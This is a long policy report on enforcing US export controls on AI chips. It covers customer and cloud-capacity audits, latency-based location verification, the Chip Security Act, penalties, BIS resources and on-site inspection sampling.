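The programme is voluntary, so a company that plans to divert chips can stay out of it if it can buy them without a licence. The November rule ended licence-free purchases for most buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Honest operators there now have a stronger reason to apply to the programme, if BIS keeps it open.

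### Four proposals from 2026

Avellar and Grunewald propose four checks on customers and their use of chips, and think each could be in place within about a year. Their ratings of the checks are judgements rather than test results. A check rated "medium" gives real assurance, but a sophisticated evader can get round it. An evader with moderate resources can defeat a check rated "low".

| Proposal | What it would establish | Maturity | Effectiveness |
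|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Who owns and controls a high-risk buyer | Established | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether the seller did its checks properly | Relatively established | Medium |
| Cross-checks of declared use | Whether the stated use fits the customer's business | Relatively established | Low |
| Audits of capacity supplied | How much computing each cloud customer received | Novel | Medium |

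The enhanced checks would apply to buyers that raise red flags. A seller would have to verify the buyer's owners, directors and sites, screen them against the main blacklists, and sign a standard form confirming that it had resolved every flag. Many sellers already collect some of this information but may not compare it with official registers.

Outside auditors or screening services accredited by BIS would report on each customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. BIS software would compare the reports with licence applications and shipping records, and flag large customers missing a report. A buyer could still split its order among several shell companies to keep each below the limit. The accreditation system does not exist yet, and an auditor chosen and paid by the seller might be reluctant to find fault.

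In a cross-check of declared use, a chip seller or cloud provider compares a customer's stated plans with company registers, annual reports and similar documents. A small biology laboratory that wants an unusual amount of computing power would attract attention. A smuggler can get round the check by buying a real technology company, which is why the check has a low rating.

The capacity audits would cover cloud providers. For each large customer, the provider would calculate:

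computing supplied = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that runs 760 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed performs about 7.8 × 10²³ operations. The provider would take the figures from its billing records and its logs of which chips it assigned to each customer. It would report the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year. If it does not measure what percentage of peak speed the chips reach, it could assume a typical percentage or estimate it from their power consumption.

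The formula measures total computing, while the November rule limits the computing power available at any one time. A Chinese company that exceeded the limit by renting 5,000 H100s for one week would average fewer than 200 over a six-month report. To enforce the rule, auditors would therefore also need the highest number of chips assigned at once, which the same logs should show. Reports twice a year might also come too late, since Moonshot apparently trained K3 in two to three months.

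### Customers who split their use

A customer can hide the total computing power it rents from a provider by opening several accounts, perhaps through different subsidiaries. The provider can link the accounts if they share an ultimate parent, a bank account or the same administrators. It is much less likely to notice that the customer also rents from other providers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information as American banks do to detect fraud and money laundering. If a Chinese developer rented 300 B200s from each of five companies, each rental would fall below the threshold of about 333 chips, but companies that shared information could see that the total was 1,500, four and a half times the threshold. Providers could also warn one another about customers they had turned away, which would make it harder for a customer who failed one company's checks to rent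 from another.

Sharing would reveal such splitting, but the splitting might still be legal because the November rule does not count unlinked sites together. BIS would at least learn how common it is and could decide whether to set a limit for each customer across all providers. The system would also depend on reliable identity checks, because five shell companies with no visible connection would still look like five separate customers.

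The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. A provider's customer list and the amount each customer uses are valuable to its competitors, and a database of who is training what would attract spies. Providers could send this information to BIS or a neutral body instead of to one another, but they would still have to comply with privacy laws in several countries. False matches could also lead providers to refuse honest customers with similar names or addresses.

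Foreign providers would also have to take part. A system limited to American companies would have missed INF Tech's lease in Jakarta and Tencent's in Osaka.

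## Verifying where a chip is, and the proposal to require it

Even after investigating a customer thoroughly before delivery, a seller may not know where the chips are a month later. Location verification is any method that lets an outside party confirm where a chip is. The method that has attracted the most interest measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted computer. Nvidia already offers software that does this, and in November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it.

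Congress may soon require some form of verification for advanced chips sent abroad. The requirement is in the Chip Security Act, which is part of the defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December 2026. The bill had not become law by 9 December.

### How a delay limits the distance

The trusted computer, called a landmark server, is at a known location, such as a data centre in Singapore. It sends the chip a random number, known as a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key held inside it and sends back the result. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have produced. This proof of identity is called attestation. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

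Nothing travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in air. If a reply reaches Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away if the signal went by fibre, or 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away however it travelled. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore.

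| Round-trip time to Singapore | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A cautious regulator would use the speed-of-light limit, because radio links can carry a signal faster than fibre. The reply would have to arrive within about 13 milliseconds to rule out Hainan, the Chinese island province about 2,000 km from Singapore.

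Chips that really are in much of Malaysia should be able to do that. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, so a signal in a perfectly straight fibre would take 3.1 milliseconds to make the round trip. Real cables bend, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays tripled the time to just over 9 milliseconds, the speed of light would still limit the chip to within about 1,400 km of Singapore. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to that limit.

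Location is much harder to verify close to China. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border. Even with a landmark server in the city, a chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond to prove it was not in China, which leaves very little time to sign the reply. This gap matters because C4ADS found restricted chips passing through Vietnam.

The method also cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city. It is better at showing that a chip is outside China than at showing that it is at the address on a licence. If an approved buyer in Singapore sold its servers to a blacklisted company across town, the servers' replies would hardly change.

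### Why a slow reply proves little

A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one in Johor whose internet provider sends traffic through Tokyo. A busy network or an overloaded server can cause the same delay. The landmark server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, because one fast reply is enough to show that the chip was nearby at that moment. An honest owner whose replies are always slow can usually get a better connection.

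Avellar and Grunewald point out that a smuggler could delay the replies to obscure where a chip is. The delay would hide the chip's position but would not make it look closer to the landmark server, so the chip would still fail to prove that it was outside China. Investigators should treat persistently slow replies as a lead, since timing alone cannot show whether the owner has done anything wrong.

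A chip that does not reply is just as hard to interpret. It may be in China, broken, switched off, or on a network its owner has disconnected from the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would permanently stop replying each year without any smuggling. A regulator would need to know what had happened to each of them, because otherwise smugglers could report missing chips as failures.

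### Satellite positioning and trackers in shipments

Satellite positioning, which smartphones use, is poorly suited to verifying where a chip is. A satellite receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the outside party has to trust the report, whereas a landmark server does its own timing. Satellite signals are also so faint that they seldom get through the roof and metal racks of a data centre, and radio equipment can imitate them. Today's AI chips have no receiver, so server makers would have to add one, with an aerial, to every machine.

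Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers reportedly had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

These trackers work during transport, when a chip is switched off and cannot respond to a landmark server. They can lead agents to a warehouse or show that a shipment supposedly bound for Malaysia went on to Hong Kong. But their batteries run down, and they follow the box or server they are attached to, which may no longer contain the chips. Smugglers also know about them. One of Reuters' sources had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers, and according to US court papers, one alleged smuggler told another to look for them carefully. Trackers are therefore useful for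 following a suspicious shipment but unsuitable for monitoring hundreds of thousands of chips for years.

### Costs and the first working versions

Timing a chip's replies would cost little compared with the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald, using figures from an earlier study by Brass and Aarne, estimate that developing the firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) would cost under $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while an H100 costs about $25,000. Neither figure includes the staff needed to investigate chips that reply slowly or not at all, which could become the largest expense.

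Avellar and Grunewald say a rudimentary version has already been built for the H100, which suggests that at least some existing chips could take part without new hardware. It is weaker evidence of how the method would perform across thousands of networks or against an owner trying to defeat it.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it would work first on Blackwell chips, which have more of the necessary security features. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the condition and performance of their machines.

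The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, has been optional. On 30 November 2026, a day before House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as saying that the free tool would "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region also have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

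Fleet Intelligence combines signal delays with other data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all of them were B200s, they would account for only a little over 1% of the computing power of the American AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025. Smugglers also had no reason to take part, because participation has been voluntary until now.

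The new requirement targets the right kind of company, since Megaspeed and the Bangkok firm that press reports identify as Company-1 were both foreign cloud or data-centre businesses. But Nvidia had not announced a start date or said whether companies must install the software on equipment they already own, according to 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). The requirement would have missed front companies such as Hao Global in Texas, which was neither foreign nor a cloud provider.

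Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing to supply or support customers that do not comply. That threat matters most to companies that want to keep buying. A front company set up to place one large order could accept the requirement, take delivery and never connect the machines.

### Where timing fails

The method cannot work until someone installs the chips and connects them to a network. According to prosecutors, Company-1's servers went to China soon after delivery, before they had run in a Southeast Asian data centre. Landmark servers would have received no replies from them, but for the first weeks that would have looked like an ordinary delay in building a data centre.

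With a deadline for connecting new chips, a missing reply would have been stronger evidence of a problem. The replica servers in Company-1's warehouse contained no working chips that could sign a reply. If Supermicro had required every server to report within 60 days, the machines that allegedly left for China between late April and mid-May 2025 would all have been overdue by mid-July, several weeks before Supermicro sent its auditors. The chips would already have been gone, but the company could have stopped further deliveries sooner.

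The Megaspeed case is less favourable to the method. Nvidia says it later found substantially all of the missing chips in other warehouses. If so, the chips were probably still switched off, and a landmark server could not have distinguished them from chips in China, so someone would still have had to visit the warehouses.

An evader might also try to fake a connected chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast private connection could make a chip look closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. No signal can travel faster than light, so this should not work for a chip in Shenzhen that has to reply to Singapore within 5 milliseconds. The risk is greater near the Chinese border, or where landmark servers are so far apart that the verifier has to accept slow replies.

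The system also depends on its computers and keys being secure. Anyone who took control of a landmark server could make it record false times. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place from an approved data centre while the chip ran in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes protection against physical tampering as essential, and says it may have to withstand attackers with a government's resources. A smuggler who wants to resell 200 chips would probably not try to extract their keys, but a state-backed laboratory might, even though it would have to repeat the work for each chip.

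Even a perfect location-verification system would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. It could correctly confirm that a B200 is in Osaka, Japan, while Tencent uses the chip from Shenzhen. It would also do little about chips that have already been smuggled, because the owners of those chips have no reason to install the software or respond to a landmark server.

### What CSET concluded

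In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares methods by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily the verifier can repeat them. Timing ranked above other ways of locating a chip remotely, and above inventory software, video inspections and requests to post chips in for checking. It also costs less than physical inspections and is easier to extend to more chips. The researchers would still keep inspectors to follow up the leads it produces.

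They concluded that location verification would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that was "feasible but non-trivial". But they found "significant shortcomings" that limited its value, and said these had received too little attention in the debate.

Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic, rating the method as highly effective. The difference partly reflects which chips are being considered. A fast signed reply from a connected chip far from China is very strong evidence of its location, and an inspector could hardly provide better. But the method provides no evidence about chips still in their boxes, and the largest alleged diversions involved chips at that stage.

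The two groups also differ on who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers set up the landmark servers, as Nvidia has done. CSET would give the job to an independent organisation certified by BIS, because a manufacturer has a conflict of interest. If Nvidia learned from its own servers that a large customer's chips had disappeared, reporting it could cost the company billions of dollars in sales and expose failures in its own checks.

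CSET also wants a single body to keep a record of where each chip should be, even after it changes owners several times. Without that record, a chip's reply to a landmark server can show that the chip is in Jakarta, but not whether it was supposed to be there or in Singapore. BIS keeps no such record.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version the same month, and its backers included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require advanced chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. Companies would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or that someone had tampered with its security.

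The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the department a year instead of 180 days. The text requires a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism no longer has to be in the chip itself.

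The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to accept, and any one of them could be enough. The options include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, statements by companies about where their chips are, and timed replies to a landmark server.

These options differ greatly in strength. The executives at Company-1 who allegedly supplied false end-user records could also have signed a false statement about where the servers were. If the department accepted such statements on their own, the law would add paperwork but make few schemes harder. Diversion through data-centre companies could become much riskier if the department required timed replies from every connected chip and investigated any that did not reply.

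CSET reasonably recommends that each company choose its own method at first, so that the industry can develop and test several. BIS could then require those that worked best. That plan depends on BIS ending the trial period and rejecting weak methods that companies would already have paid to set up.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, objects mainly to the deadlines and to the word "periodic", which would allow an owner to prepare for an audit. The department could act before the deadline, but if President Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. That delay could matter a good deal if smuggling continues at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

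The committee's text covers chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers inside a foreign country. Chips already in a foreign data centre therefore seem to fall outside it as long as they stay there and their owner and use don't change. If the owner later sold them to another company, the requirement would apply, but BIS would have to find out about the sale.

### The defence bill of December 2026

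Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so lawmakers often use it to pass measures that might otherwise stall. In July 2026 they moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, and negotiators from both chambers then worked on a common text.

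The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published that text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the bill. The negotiators may have changed the wording that the House committee approved in March.

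The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict more sales of chip-making equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters that the legislation would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. That could strengthen the legal basis of the November rule, for which BIS had to rely on its power over physical goods.

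On 9 December the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms for debate, before final votes in both chambers. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the three measures. His committee oversees export controls in the Senate, so his support removed a possible obstacle. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days, after which it would need the president's signature. Some people feared that Congress might tie it to a temporary budget, which could increase the risk of a government shutdown.

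### Whether the technology is ready

Chip companies have argued that location tracking is untested and that Congress should not require it before anyone knows how well it works. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill. But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia had privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

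This account of a private conversation supports a bill Foster wants to pass, but Nvidia's public actions are consistent with it. The company has built a system based on signal delays, says it covers more than 100,000 processors, and is requiring foreign neoclouds to use it. Nvidia would therefore have difficulty arguing that such a system cannot be built.

The industry's argument is stronger if "untested" means untested against people trying to deceive the system. Operators who install Fleet Intelligence to look after their own machines want accurate replies, but a smuggler has a reason to falsify them. Nobody has published a large trial under those conditions. The government could arrange one by shipping some chips to undisclosed places and paying specialists to disguise their location. The trial would measure how often the system missed a diverted chip and how often it wrongly flagged an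 honest owner.

Nvidia has also become more willing to admit that smuggling occurs. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was working to improve its safeguards.

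Location verification could also benefit honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if chip owners could cheaply prove where their chips were, the US government would have less reason to restrict whole countries that smugglers ship through. A Malaysian university that now has to apply for a licence to buy one server might instead agree to have its chips respond to a landmark server. The November rule includes no such exchange, and the companies best placed to ask for one are those that would otherwise lose sales.

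### Fears of a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. It also said that, according to experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was mature. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that it expected to resume H20 sales to China.

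Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected the idea of a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. He argued that this would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit, and compared it with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave authorities a way to read encrypted messages. Researchers soon found flaws in the device.

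To have its reply timed, the chip only has to sign a number. The landmark server can then identify the chip and estimate roughly how far away it could be. This does not require a kill switch, access to the owner's data, or any other control over the chip. Nvidia similarly says its own software can read information from the machines but cannot change how they work.

The worry is still understandable, because some proposals have gone beyond checking location. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to prevent chips from starting without proper export authorisation. The original Chip Security Act directed the government to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would work only with a valid licence and mention deactivating chips found in restricted countries. A foreign buyer could reasonably fear that a firmware update adding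 a location check might be followed by one adding a remote shutdown.

Separating the two functions could reduce that fear. If the manufacturer published the code that answers landmark servers, outside experts could check that it did nothing else. An independent operator, as CSET suggests, would also keep customers' data away from Nvidia. Owners would still have to trust the parts of the chip that nobody outside the company can inspect, as they do with any advanced processor.

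These assurances may not persuade Beijing, which also has commercial reasons to distrust American chips. The committee's text would apply to chips exported to any foreign country, including H200s that BIS has licensed for China. A Shanghai company that bought its chips lawfully could still have to let an American-approved system check where they are. Chinese officials who want companies to buy from Huawei could cite that requirement as a reason to keep the licensed chips out.

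## Inspections, penalties and cooperation abroad

When a chip stops replying to a landmark server, BIS has a lead, but an investigator still has to find out where the chip went and who sent it there. BIS shares that work with the Justice Department. Outside the United States, it depends on governments whose interests differ from those of the US government.

### From a lead to a case

Some cases start with a tip, as the New Jersey warehouse case did, and others with a suspicious order. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a group that allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and invented a buyer in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second one for 500 servers also failed. Authorities took the three suspects into custody in March 2026, almost two and a half years after the first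 order. The accusations were still untested at that point.

Companies also report their own violations, partly because BIS normally reduces the penalty if they do. Customs data can reveal routes that nobody has reported, but other countries hold most of the records of a shipment's later legs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out end-use checks abroad to examine the goods or the buyer directly. Its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* describes two kinds. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether a buyer is genuine before BIS decides on a licence application. In a post-shipment verification, the officer checks whether the buyer received the goods and is using them lawfully. If the buyer's government keeps preventing a check, BIS can put the buyer on a warning list and later on the Entity List.

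BIS can then bring a civil case itself, usually without having to prove intent. It can impose a fine and bar the offender from dealing in US goods. For a criminal conviction, the Justice Department has to prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

### What a smuggler stands to lose

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). The maximum criminal penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Courts can also confiscate the goods and the proceeds.

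Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the civil maximum was too low. He compared it with the limit for illegal arms exports, about $1.2 million per transaction. The comparison is more relevant to cheap components than to AI servers, because BIS can already fine a seller twice the value of the goods. For two eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, that is $1.2 million.

The maximum fine, twice the sale price, is also high compared with the profit. By his own account, the broker known as Mike made $50 million before expenses on a $230 million sale, for which the maximum fine would be $460 million. Even if he kept his profit when caught, such deals would lose money on average once the chance of paying the full fine exceeded 11%. A smuggler who sells chips for twice what they cost him keeps a larger share of each sale as profit, so the chance would have to exceed 25%.

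BIS may be unable to collect a fine, because a Shenzhen broker can ignore it and a front company may have no money to pay it. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, by contrast had assets and a business to protect. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China.

A House bill would raise the limits to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025), published by his office. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, the latest step listed in *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* on wtfvote.us. The higher limit would roughly halve the break-even chance in Mike's case, to about 5%, but it would not help BIS collect from anyone beyond its reach.

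### BIS's budget, officers and computers

The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The enforcement figures below come from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
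| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The full request is less than the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China through Company-1 within a few weeks in 2025. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than the enforcement unit's budget for 2026.

Congress had not granted the increase by the end of November. The House Appropriations Committee's bill provides the full $450 million (*FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*). Members approved it by only 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), though the bill also funds many other agencies. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own version on 12 November, with $414.2 million for BIS (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*,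 2026).

Neither bill had become law, and a temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December. A senator quoted in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) expected another temporary measure to last until February or March. Such measures generally keep spending at current levels, so BIS might have to enforce the November rule for months on its existing budget.

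Agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). With 220 working days a year, an agent would have less than five days a year for each case or lead.

BIS has covered South-East Asia especially thinly. One of the eleven overseas officer posts it lists is in Singapore, and that post also covers Malaysia and Australia. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* says a single officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Kessler's figure of 25 officials abroad is more recent, but he did not say how many work in the region. The November rule will probably give those officials more work, because exports to four South-East Asian countries now need licences and BIS may want to check the buyers first.

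The rule also covers Brazil. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in September 2024 BIS had no officer in South America and sometimes flew agents there from the United States. An agent on a short trip can check a delivery but has little time to get to know local companies or return unannounced.

BIS's computers are another weakness. The Heritage Foundation says the agency relies on systems from 2006 and 2008 that cannot handle the current number of applications. An older account, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, describes databases that crashed routinely and analysts who worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. Such tools make it hard to notice that two buyers in different countries share a director, or that a customer has ordered far more chips than its electricity supply could power.

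Peters argues that more money would pay for itself. In fiscal 2025 his unit received $87 million and helped bring in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But a few large companies can account for much of such a total, so doubling the staff would not necessarily double it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan showing what staff it needed.

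### Rewards for whistle-blowers

Informants can tell BIS about schemes its own staff would never find. Warehouse workers, freight agents and compliance staff may see that a shipment's papers are false. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give them a financial reason to report it.

Under the House version, an informant would receive 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million that the government collected because of their information, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Foreigners could qualify, and employees could sue an employer who retaliated. Grunewald and Fist calculated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. An informant would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million fine, far more than a warehouse worker could expect from the smugglers.

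Grunewald and Fist based their proposal on the US financial regulator's programme, which had paid whistle-blowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. The reward depends on the fine collected, and the companies fined by that regulator can usually pay. But a worker who exposes a front company with no money might stop a large shipment and receive nothing. A fixed payment for seized chips would suit such cases better.

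The Senate passed its version of the whistle-blower bill unanimously on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, where wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as "held at the desk", meaning it was waiting for the House to act. A House committee had approved a similar bill 43–1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The whistle-blower bill was not among the three chip measures that Bloomberg named as part of December's defence bill. Unless it passes by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

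### Physical checks proposed in 2026

Avellar and Grunewald propose several ways to check where chips are. The table gives their ratings, which compare costs only in general terms.

| Check | What it could catch | Main cost | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Papers that name different buyers, quantities or destinations | Staff time, which software could reduce | Low |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips and replicas | Travel and skilled staff | High |
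| Fixed cameras | Removal of equipment from a room | Cameras and secure connections | Medium |
| Directed video tour | Missing racks or wrong serial numbers | Staff time at both ends | Medium |
| Return request | Chips that have left the country | Shipping, idle servers and secure storage | High |

In document tracing, an auditor picks chips at random and follows them through licences, invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts. This could have exposed Hsu's first shipment, since he had said the baseboards were staying in the United States but they went by air to Singapore and Hong Kong. Tracing works less well against consistent forgeries, or after a foreign company has resold the chips and refuses to share its records.

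An on-site inspector can compare serial numbers with the seller's records, look for tampered labels and have servers switched on. The inspector should also check who is showing them round. At one inspection in the Supermicro case, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

BIS's enforcement unit costs about $408,000 a year per position, so sending two inspectors to a site for a week would cost roughly $16,000, plus travel. That is little compared with the $50 million worth of chips a site might hold. Trained inspectors are scarcer than money, and Avellar and Grunewald would send them mainly to high-risk sites.

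Live video would let auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. Fixed cameras can watch a room continuously, and each camera should be in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. On a directed tour, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to substitute old or AI-generated footage. Even genuine video of working servers does not show which building they are in, so the auditor also needs evidence of the camera's location.

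Under a return request, BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check the chip and then return it. A smuggler who had already sold the chip would have to persuade the new owner to remove it from a working server and send it back across two borders. The deadline would not make this impossible, because a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes only about four hours. Staff would also have to check the chip's electronic identity, because a smuggler could put the right serial number on a different chip.

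Avellar and Grunewald think this would burden owners very little, since data centres already replace faulty chips. The cost depends on whether a spare is available. At the hourly price implied by Datasection's contract, an owner loses about $370 in rent when a B200 is away for five days. If its whole eight-chip server has to stop, the loss is nearly $3,000, or about $89,000 for 30 chips from 30 servers. BIS could prevent most of that loss by lending replacements, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but it would have to buy and store them.

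Private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of this work, which would let BIS check more sites without hiring an inspector for each one. Exporters could pay for the audits. BIS would still need its own staff to recheck some audits and investigate the findings, because auditors who report a locked room have no police powers to search it.

### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to look at every chip. If a share *f* of a large site's chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* at random:

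chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, each chip picked has a 90% chance of being present. The chance that all 30 are present is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

| Share missing | Sample of 10 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
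| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row roughly matches Megaspeed's case, in which 50,000 of 136,000 processors are unaccounted for. The size of the site hardly matters, so checking 30 chips tells an inspector about as much at a site with 50,000 as at one with 2,000. Small thefts are much harder to find, and an inspector would have to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing.

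The calculation assumes that the inspector picks from the seller's list of delivered chips and that the chips on site are real. If the site's operator supplies the list instead, it can leave out chips it has resold. If every missing server has been replaced with a replica that passes for a working one, even an inspector who checks a sample of 1,000 will find nothing missing.

A single missing chip does not prove smuggling either. If 0.45% of chips fail in a year and the owner keeps no record of replacements, a sample of 30 has about a 13% chance of including at least one that is missing only because it failed. The owner should therefore have to keep faulty chips, or proof of what happened to them.

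### What transit countries do, and what they want

US inspectors have no power to search a building or arrest anyone in Malaysia or Singapore, so BIS needs the local authorities for both. On its own, BIS can make access a condition of a licence and refuse further chips if the owner objects.

Singapore requires permits for some strategic goods that pass through its port or airport. Exceptions may depend on how long the goods stay and whether they remain in a free-trade zone, according to a guide by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020). In February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 places, arrested nine people and charged three of them in the server fraud case. Singapore's main interest is protecting its reputation for honest trade rather than enforcing US controls.

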